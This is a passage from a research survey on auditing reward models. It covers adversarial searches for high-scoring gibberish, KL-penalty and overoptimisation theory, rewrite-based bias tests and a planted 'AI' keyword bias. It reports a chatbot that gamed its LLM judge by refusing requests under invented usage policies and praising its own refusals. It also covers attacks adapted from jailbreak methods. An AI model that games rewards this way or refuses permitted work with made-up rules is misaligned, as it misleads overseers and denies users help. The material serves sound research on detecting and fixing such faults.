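Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied full-length answers in *One Bias After Another*. They took 4,800 answers written by various language models and measured how typical each was of one particular model's style, by calculating how much more likely the answer was under that model than under nine others. They then correlated this measure with the scores of five reward models. The average strength of the correlations was only about 0.1, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4, which corresponds to between 4% and 16% of the variation in the reward rankings. They also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher.

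These correlations show that reward is linked to the habits of particular language models in ordinary text. They don't prove that reward models favour a style for its own sake, because answers typical of a better language model may also be better answers. They also don't show whether "freedom" and "love" make any difference in ordinary text.

Testing that directly would mean ranking longer answers, but ranking all of them soon becomes impossible as length increases. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers, and each would need its own run of the reward model. Christian and colleagues instead used a gradient search for longer answers. It found similar patterns in one reward model, but it can miss answers that a complete ranking would include.

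## What does a wider search for high-scoring text reveal?

Gemma's vocabulary allows about 17 quadrillion three-token answers, and scoring them all at a million per second would take more than 500 years. A search for longer answers therefore has to score a tiny sample and use the results to choose what to try next.

### Swapping one token at a time

Christian and colleagues adapted a method that other researchers had developed to bypass chatbots' safety training. It starts with a string of filler tokens, uses the gradient of the score to estimate which replacements would raise the score, tries some of them, and repeats, keeping the number of tokens fixed.

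The researchers ran the wider search on the GRM reward model built on the smallest Gemma. When the question asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the best single token was "LOVE" in capitals, at 4.56. Putting the same word between two pairs of asterisks, which chatbots use for bold type, raised the score to 9.05. The top twenty or so single tokens scored within about 0.7 points of one another, so for this reward model the formatting mattered much more than the choice among good words. Ranking single tokens could not have shown this, because asterisks alone don't answer the question.

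When the prompt no longer asked for one word, the search produced longer and stranger answers. One answer to the question about the best thing ever ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68. Another search started from a sensible sentence about the question being subjective and ended with different text that scored 9.34, so at least one of the two searches had stopped short of the optimum. As in the one-word rankings, evasive answers scored well for both the best and the worst thing, and "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both kinds of question. Christian and colleagues note that many of the high-scoring strings are ungrammatical, and that this probably distinguishes the reward model from any language model trained on it.

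### Training a language model to find readable errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to do the searching. They rewarded it for answers that the target reward model scored above its average for ordinary answers but that a second reward model scored very low. The second model stands in for human judgement, which would be too slow to consult at every step. Because the language model starts as an ordinary chatbot, most of its output is still recognisable as language.

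Four people then compared pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each one. An attack succeeded if they preferred the answer that the target reward model had scored lower. As a baseline, the researchers trained a chatbot on the target reward in the normal way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Target reward model | Success, trained attacker | Success, normal training for too long | Fault the attacker found |
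|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | High scores for text without punctuation |

All three reward models were among the best on RewardBench, and each had a different fault. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so an auditor can't assume that one reward model's fault exists in another. In a simulated version of the experiment, the overtrained chatbot mostly wrote good answers with small quirks such as too much formatting. The attacker found faults that ordinary training had rarely reached.

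Human judges were hard to replace with language models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, while one language model judge confirmed 71% and another only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks can also mislead language model judges.

They also checked whether disagreement between two reward models indicates low quality. Disagreement was useless for judging ordinary answers, where its correlation with quality was −0.05, but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers. Disagreement is therefore better for finding extreme errors than for ranking everyday text.

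The researchers then added about 1,000 of the attacks to the training data, each marked as the worse answer in its pair, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, their attacker no longer succeeded. Chatbots trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although the whole process took three times the computing time. Adding more attacks made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. The attacker's failure is also weak evidence that other attackers would fail. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that current methods of this kind often fail to protect against attacks that differ from those used in training.

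### Good answers that score badly

A search for the optimum can't find a good answer that the reward model wrongly scores low, because it never ranks near the top. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for errors in both directions. Their method, REFORM, uses one language model trained on people's preferences and another trained on the same preferences reversed. The first writes answers that should be good, and at each step REFORM chooses one of the model's most likely next tokens to lower the reward. The second writes answers that should be bad, and REFORM steers those towards a high reward.

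If the reward model ranks the new text on the wrong side of the original comparison, the program adds a corrected pair to the training data. No one labels the new text, so the method depends on the first model writing good answers and the second writing bad ones. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this with two large language models rather than people.

The researchers tested REFORM on two data sets about harmful and harmless answers. It added about 10% to the number of training pairs. The retrained reward models were more robust on average when the researchers padded the test answers, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, though slightly less so when they capitalised them. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one data set and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With only 512 test pairs in each, the standard error is about 2 points, so these results are too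 imprecise to show whether retraining reduced accuracy.

Pathmanathan and Huang point out that the method finds failures but not the reasons for them. Someone still has to work out what the wrongly scored answers have in common.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The attackers described so far write more or less in English. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed this restriction. They had a language model write answers, but a fixed rule replaced each token with another before the text reached the reward model, turning it into a jumble of code fragments, punctuation and words from several languages. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise the jumble's score. The search needed only the reward model's scores.

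The main target was a Llama-based Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the leaderboard. The researchers ran eight attacks on each of 100 prompts, tried two replacement rules, and repeated everything on a Qwen-based reward model.

| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Attacks that beat GPT-5's answer | Average score, Qwen-based model | Attacks that beat GPT-5's answer |
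|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Gibberish, first rule | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second rule | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.63, and a text that repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" scored 43.75.

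The high scores belong to particular patterns that random sampling would almost never produce. Random token sequences are at least as unlike the reward model's training data, but they scored far below GPT-5, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the high scores. Length alone can't explain them either, because each random sequence was 2,048 tokens long, the maximum for the attacks. Before training, the second rule's texts averaged −18.15, and about 1% of them beat GPT-5.

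The patterns also have to be long to score highly. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the first rule's texts, every version up to 1,792 tokens scored lower on average than GPT-5's answers. The average then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 at the full 2,048 tokens, so an auditor who tested only shorter texts would have found nothing alarming.

### Would a trained language model ever write it?

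Whether such an optimum matters depends on how a developer uses the reward model. Under a KL penalty, a language model pays for writing text that its starting model would hardly ever write. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives a convenient form of the formula from the first section. For two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

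where $\beta$ is again the penalty strength. Taking logarithms gives a simple test. Suppose a bad answer starts out less likely than a good one by a handicap of $h$ nats, where each nat divides the probability by $e$, or about 2.72. The bad answer ends up likelier than the good one only if $\beta$ is below its score advantage divided by $h$.

The best gibberish scored 26.3 points more than GPT-5's answers on average (43.78 − 17.48). Its handicap has to be assumed, but a search for high-scoring text in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a rough guide. The best 133-token string it found had a log probability of about −1,340 nats under an ordinary chatbot, or 10 nats per token. At that rate, 2,048 tokens would come to about 20,000 nats. The gibberish is repetitive, which makes it easier to predict, so 10,000 nats is a reasonable guess for its handicap.

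The table compares it with the gushing answer from the first section, which started at 10% while the plain answer started at 90%. The figures for the unpunctuated answer are invented to show a case in between.

| Bad answer | Score advantage | Handicap in nats | Likelier than the good answer if $\beta$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gushing | 1 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| Unpunctuated | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Gibberish | 26.3 | 10,000 | 0.0026 |

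With a penalty strength of 0.1, an advantage of 26.3 points offsets only 263 of the 10,000 nats, so the optimal policy would practically never write this gibberish. The same penalty would make the gushing answer almost certain. Flaws such as flattery and unnecessary length are therefore more serious than gibberish for a developer who uses a KL penalty. They gain few points, but the starting model already writes that way some of the time.

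A tighter limit on KL can make such flaws more prominent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that fit a language model directly to preference data. Small models, and models kept close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length did not stop performance from eventually falling, and may have made the fall worse.

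The threshold of 0.0026 is only a rough guide. Doubling every score would double the threshold. It is also based on comparing one string with one answer. If many strings score equally well, their combined handicap is smaller than that of any one of them.

The formula suggests that an auditor should report a fault's score advantage together with the text's probability under the model the developer will start from. A list sorted by score alone would put the gibberish first and the gushing answer last, even though the gushing answer is the one users would see.

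However, a KL penalty constrains only the model being trained. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and rank answers. In those uses, someone who wants a high score can write gibberish without incurring the penalty.

### How far can optimisation go?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of what happens as a language model moves away from its starting point. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its score under the gold model.

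They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This moves the model by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

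where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the proxy. The first term is the early gain, and the second is the damage from exploiting the proxy's errors.

Suppose $a$ = 0.8 and $b$ = 0.16 for best-of-$n$. The gold score rises to 0.64 at a KL divergence of 1 and peaks at 1.0 when the divergence is 6.25. It then falls back to 0.64 at a divergence of 16 and to zero at 25, where the optimisation has produced no net gain. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at $d = e^{a/b-1}$.

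Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger agents often exploited faults that smaller ones missed.

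Using a KL penalty did not change the gold score that models had at a given distance from the starting model, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their gold model also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

The curves have also fit results outside their original setting. The 2024 study of direct methods found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits those methods too, when a language model's verdicts replace the gold score. But Gao and colleagues could not find an equally simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data, and a developer needs such a rule to decide how far to train.

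Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply such a rule. They imagine that each possible answer has an independent true reward, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the preference data contain $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of all answers suits a given prompt, and the model may move by at most $K$ nats, then

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

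$K$ sets a limit because a shift of $K$ nats can raise the average of a bell curve by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which explains the square-root rise at the start of Gao and colleagues' curves. $M$ sets a limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about the rest. Moving beyond that point can't bring any gain and risks exploiting errors.

With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 1, the most generous case, the limit is about 13 nats, which allows a gain of at most 5.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats and raise the largest possible gain to 5.6 standard deviations.

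In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the square root of the logarithm of $M$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The assumption of independent rewards is still a strong one, because real reward models generalise from the answers they have seen to similar ones.

### When does a KL penalty fail?

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good result when the learned reward is partly wrong. They treated the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and the answer depends on how common very large errors are.

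Suppose the chance that the starting model writes an answer with an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. The chance of an error above 1,000 is then one in a billion. A model that writes such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead writes answers with errors above a million, one in every 100,000 answers is enough to gain the same 10 points, and the divergence drops to 0.0003. With even larger errors, it can gain any amount of reward for almost no penalty while its answers are, on average, no better than before.

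This works only if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With a light-tailed error, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. If a chatbot gave the best string from their search 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the original chatbot would be 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only 0.026 points. With the assumed handicap, a divergence of 13 nats would allow a chatbot to write Zhang and colleagues' gibberish about 0.13% of the time, for an average gain of 0.03 points. Picking the best of about a million ordinary answers produces the same divergence of 13 nats. Both searches covered only a tiny fraction of the possible text, so heavy tails could still exist.

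Light-tailed error alone doesn't guarantee that weakening the KL penalty will keep raising the true reward. The proof by Kwa and colleagues also assumes that the error is independent of quality and that the true reward has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality are not independent. Padding an answer could raise the error while lowering the quality. A KL penalty does little to prevent this, because padded answers are ordinary text.

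### Training with little or no penalty

Developers often leave out the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large training runs that succeeded without one, and calls KL control a last-resort hedge. Those runs mainly trained models to reason, and one used programmed rules as the reward, so they are weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimise without a penalty.

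*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the KL penalty does help with learned rewards. Training without a safeguard usually gave only a modest improvement over the starting model. With the penalty, the result on the paper's main measure rose from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model and from 26.3% to 52.8% for the largest. Penalising steep gradients during training worked even better in most cases. The researchers tuned the strength of each method separately, which may explain why they saw a benefit that Gao and colleagues did not.

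Even without a penalty, training may never reach the high-scoring gibberish. A language model learns from answers it has written, and a fluent model would never happen to write 2,048 tokens of the right gibberish. Zhang and colleagues' replacement rules solved this problem for the attacker by turning everything it wrote into gibberish from the start. An ordinary chatbot would probably have to write low-scoring nonsense for a long time before it reached the high-scoring kind, and training pushes it away from low scores.

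Strange but fluent answers are much easier to reach. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots without a KL penalty, after finding that one did not improve performance. The gold judge was a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, and smaller judges learned to imitate its scores. When the small judge scored straight away, the chatbot's gold score eventually fell while its training reward kept rising, as Gao and colleagues had found. When the small judge reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose to a very high level.

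The chatbot now refused the request, claimed that it broke a usage policy invented to fit it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. These answers scored well even though the researchers had already put a rule against score-seeking answers into the judges' instructions. The same strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public test of creative writing. There, the 8-billion-parameter chatbot beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger systems.

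Liu and colleagues found the overoptimisation in this run by reading what the chatbot wrote, and a curve of the gold score would not have shown it.

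## What do controlled rewrites of an answer reveal?

A search for high-scoring text usually turns up an answer that is odd in several ways, so an auditor can't tell which oddity raised the score. A controlled rewrite isolates one attribute, such as length or politeness. The auditor changes that attribute in an ordinary answer, scores both versions, and averages the difference over many prompts. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in that prompt's scores cancels out. The paired trajectories that Wehner and colleagues generated in a simulated building follow the same idea.

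*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing the average scores of existing long and short answers is misleading, though easier than rewriting answers. If the negative film reviews in a data set happen to contain more typos than the positive ones, comparing reviews with and without typos mixes the effect of typos with that of sentiment. The comparison can then show a large effect for an attribute that the reward model ignores.

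Writing thousands of pairs by hand would take too long, so researchers have a language model rewrite the answers, but it often changes more than they asked for.

### When the tone changes too

Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for a long answer and 1 point for a polished tone. An auditor asks a language model to lengthen a short, casual answer and change nothing else. The language model also tidies the text as it goes:

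| Version | Length | Tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Short | Casual | 2.0 |
| Rewrite | Long | Polished | 3.2 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Short | Polished | 3.0 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that length is worth 1.2 points, six times its real value. To correct this, Reber and colleagues have the language model shorten the text again and then compare the two rewrites. Both are polished, so the effect of tone cancels out and the difference is 0.2 points.

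One of their examples shows this with a real reward model. The original, a short explanation of how video game controls had evolved, began without capital letters. It scored 0.117, the longer rewrite 0.155 and the shortened rewrite 0.147. The longer rewrite scored 0.038 more than the original but only 0.007 more than the shortened rewrite, so about four-fifths of the apparent reward for length came from other changes made in the rewriting.

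If $L$ stands for lengthening an answer and $S$ for shortening it, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) averages these differences over the data:

$$\begin{aligned} &R(x, L(y)) - R(x, S(L(y))) && \text{if } y \text{ is short} \\ &R(x, L(S(y))) - R(x, S(y)) && \text{if } y \text{ is long} \end{aligned}$$

Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the correct effect on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption could easily fail. If the language model makes answers warmer when it lengthens them and blunter when it shortens them, the two rewrites differ in warmth as well as length, and rewriting twice doesn't help. The second assumption fails if the reward model scores longer answers higher only when the text is polished.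 RATE would then measure the effect of length in polished answers, which may be larger than its effect in the originals.

To test the method on a case with a known answer, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel shouldn't affect the score. But the more typos they added, the more an opening vowel appeared to lower the score, both when they compared the original reviews with one another and when they compared each original with a single rewrite. The single rewrites failed because GPT-4o corrected the typos while changing the opening. One review scored −7.6 with its typos and −5.6 after either rewrite. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero however many typos they added.

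For several leading reward models, plain comparisons of existing answers estimated much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of these comparisons. They also found that a reward model designed to correct another model's biases had reduced length bias less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity.

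Some attributes don't make sense for some texts. When GPT-4o had to rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes in a negative tone, it wrote a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A change in score for that sentence reveals little about sentiment.

### A word that shouldn't matter

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee planted a fault in a reward model in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) and used paired answers to confirm it. They first trained a language model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by quality, and the researchers trained the reward model on the best and worst answers to each prompt. Only the better answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of these pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.1%.

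Another language model then wrote two answers with similar content to each of 1,000 new prompts, one with the word "AI" and one without. The average reward was 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it, and the version with the word scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. When GPT-4.1 judged similar pairs, it preferred the version without the word 79.4% of the time. The reward model had learned the opposite of its labeller's preference, because the comparisons recorded which answers were better but not why.

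Reinforcement learning on this reward raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%, even though the reward gap was only 0.61 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size gives the higher-scoring answer a 65% chance of being preferred.

Hahm and colleagues also used outside reward models that didn't favour the word "AI" to pick the best of several answers from the tampered language model. The share of answers with "AI" still rose, because that model's good answers were the ones that contained the word. A rewrite test measures whether the reward model responds to the attribute itself, so optimisation can still change how often the attribute appears even when the test result is zero.

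### When is a preference a fault?

A reward model shouldn't score an answer higher for containing the word "AI", but a list or a longer explanation can make an answer better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had both people and reward models evaluate the same rewritten pairs. They tested five attributes with 100 questions each, and three people judged every pair.

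The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly chose it too, and the models disagreed with the majority on only 12.6% of pairs. For vagueness and unnecessary jargon, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. The strength of a preference is therefore a poor sign of whether it is a fault. The models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs.

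Where people are easily impressed, correctness is a firmer standard than agreement with them. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, giving each question a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a verbose correct answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer. A reward model can reasonably favour either length, but it should score both correct answers above the incorrect one. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, picked it less often when it was verbose, so the correction had gone too far.

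To test how reward models score uncertainty, Fein and colleagues added a fixed opening to answers, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", because having a model rewrite them could have introduced other changes. All five reward models scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Penalizing hedges is a fault even if many people like confident answers, because training on such a reward teaches a language model to hide its uncertainty.

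### Finding biases that nobody listed

All these tests begin with an attribute that someone already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automate the suspicion as well. For each topic, their program works as follows:

1. It samples answers from several language models, scores them with the reward model and has another language model propose attributes that are more common in the high-scoring answers.
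2. It rewrites answers to add each attribute. It then measures the average change in reward and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the new version.
3. It keeps the attributes that raise the reward but put the judge off, generates variations on them and repeats the test.
4. It checks the survivors on new prompts, using rewriting models from three different companies.

The researchers ran this on 20 topics against a Llama-based Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. After they removed duplicates and harmless attributes by hand, 17 candidates from 7 topics remained, and 10 of these held up on a final set of unseen prompts. The table shows four of the 10, and its last column gives the share of ordinary sampled answers that already had the attribute.

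| Attribute added | Topic | Change in reward with each rewriting model | Judge prefers new version | Already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2% | 0.0% |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 8–18% | 1.6% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 17–26% | 6.0% |
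| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 11–55% | 16.5% |

The program found the triple spaces by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the program tested typos and then doubled words, both of which lowered the reward, before it tested extra spaces.

The quotations are more worrying because they are fabricated. When the question was whether a newspaper had published a correction, one rewritten answer quoted an invented editor, "Jane Doe". Wang and colleagues then added other false but plausible details about made-up events. This raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred these versions only 16% of the time.

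The last column helps show which biases a trained language model might pick up. The model would almost never write triple spaces by chance, so a KL penalty would probably keep them out. But 6% of answers about conspiracy theories already include the mental health advice. If the advice always earned the average bonus of about 2.8 points, the formula for the optimum implies that a penalty strength below about 1 would put it in most answers. Whether that would be bad is debatable, and the judge's preference settles the question only for people who share the judge's taste. The advice is condescending to someone who has only asked whether the rapper Tupac is still alive, but it might help someone who is frightened.

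The choice of rewriting model can also change the result. Encouraging people to gather evidence raised the reward with two rewriting models but not with the third. Writing long paragraphs in answers about TikTok ideas, an attribute that failed the final test, changed the reward by +6.37, +0.27 and +0.99 with the three models. An auditor who had used only the model that gave +6.37 would have reported this attribute as the strongest bias in the study.

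### Averages that hide opposite effects

Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics:

| Topic | Change in reward from triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 |
| The AI's own consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| Everyday how-to guides | +0.25 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The average over the 20 topics is only +0.07, so an auditor who tested a mixture of prompts would have concluded that the spaces made no difference. Similarly, adding a list raised the reward by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts but by 2.30 on how-to questions, where readers often want one. Testing each topic separately helps, but a change can still have opposite effects within a topic.

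The program also misses some biases. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases, it proposed the right attribute most reliably when some sampled answers had it and others didn't. It is likely to overlook an attribute that is very rare or almost universal. Finding nothing in 13 topics is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has no biases there, although the researchers think they probably haven't missed any that are obvious and widespread.

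*BiasScope* (2026) applies automated discovery to language models that act as judges. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in preference data. Its strongest finding among the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was apologetic refusals, with an odds ratio of 161. Analyzing the data this way shows which shortcuts a reward model could learn, but not which ones it has learned. A preference for refusing dangerous requests may also be what the developers want.

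### Training a model to explain preferences

Wang and colleagues' program has to search again for every topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model that can explain the score difference between any two answers to a prompt. The model receives the prompt, both answers and which one scored higher, then lists behaviours that might account for the difference, such as answering the question directly.

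The model that writes the explanations first learns to do so by imitating GPT-4o. The researchers then test each explanation by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. A second round of training uses explanations that pass both tests as good examples and an equal number of others as bad examples.

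Requiring both tests helps guard against a rewriting model that polishes everything, because the polish would tend to raise the score in the removal test too. It helps less when the edit changes something else along with the behaviour. For example, one answer to "Why can cattle fly?" said that cattle have wings. Adding a direct reply, that cattle cannot fly, raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. But the reply also added a plainly correct statement to a muddled answer, so the reward model may have been responding to correctness.

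For one reward model, 48% of the trained model's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. If rewrites moved scores up or down at random, 25% would pass. The training helps, but an auditor should still test each explanation before relying on it.

He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering and grouping them, they arrived at six candidate biases. They illustrate each by editing the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy":

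| Candidate bias | Example of the edit |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the prediction in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Changes "can expect" to "may anticipate" |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats details from the user's question |
| Scope broadening | Mentions related measures nobody asked about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

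Fifty pairs are enough to suggest these biases but not to show how common they are. Some of the features they favor would be good in other answers. For example, the 80–90% figure is a fault here because nothing in the question supports it, but a well-founded estimate of uncertainty is useful.

A reward model can also reward good form when the content is wrong. One example from He et al. is the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. A worked solution that reached 24 scored 4.8, and a bare answer of 4 scored 2.4. Removing the steps from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.6. People generally want to see the steps, but a reward model that gives them this much weight may rank a wrong answer with steps above a correct one without them.

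### Retraining on rewritten answers

A developer can correct a bias without editing the network directly, by adding rewritten answers to the training data. He et al. took ordinary preference pairs, rewrote the rejected answer to show one of the suspected biases, and trained the reward model to keep scoring it below the preferred answer. For comparison, they trained copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. They tested the models on RewardHackBench, which measures resistance to reward hacking, and JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 kinds of bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that even strong reward models remain highly susceptible to several of these biases.

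| Reward model | Test | Before | After ordinary data | After rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

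Ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the rewrites added 4 to 5 points beyond ordinary data for the two weaker models but almost nothing for Skywork. Scores on a test of general judgement changed by less than 2 points.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a similar correction for their five attributes. Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more often than people did, so penalising those attributes overcorrected.

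*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another. Developers therefore need to repeat the rewrite tests after retraining, including those for attributes that caused no trouble before.

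## What does opening the network add?

Wang and colleagues' program found only by luck that a reward model favored triple spaces. An auditor who has the model's weights can instead look for such preferences inside the network, but must still work out what its internal parts represent and whether they affect the score.

### Splitting a score into contributions

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which gathers information from earlier words, and an MLP, which processes the result. Every block adds its output to a running list of activations, which has 4,096 numbers in a typical model with 8 billion parameters. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the final list at the last word. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, uses this to split the score:

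$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\ell}\left(w\cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w\cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\right) + b$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $h_{\text{start}}$ is the list before the first layer, $\text{attn}_\ell$ and $\text{mlp}_\ell$ are what the two blocks of layer $\ell$ add, and $b$ is a constant. The split is exact if one treats a final rescaling of the activations as part of the weights.

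Suppose the list has only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1. The text supplies (1, 0), the first layer adds (0, 1) and the second adds (2, 1). The final list is (3, 2) and the score is 6 − 2 = 4. The text contributes 2 to the score, the first layer −1 and the second 3. Reading off these contributions is called attribution.

A layer's contribution to the score can differ from the effect of deleting it, because later layers respond to the output of earlier ones. Suppose the second layer adds (2, 1) only when it detects the first layer's output. Attribution gives the first layer −1, which suggests that deleting it would raise the score to 5. But deleting it also stops the second layer from adding (2, 1), which leaves (1, 0) and a score of 2.

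Activation patching directly measures a block's effect on the score. The auditor runs the model on a good answer and a bad one, then replaces the block's output for the good answer with its output for the bad one. The auditor then recomputes the later layers and records how much the score changes.

### Attribution and effect disagree

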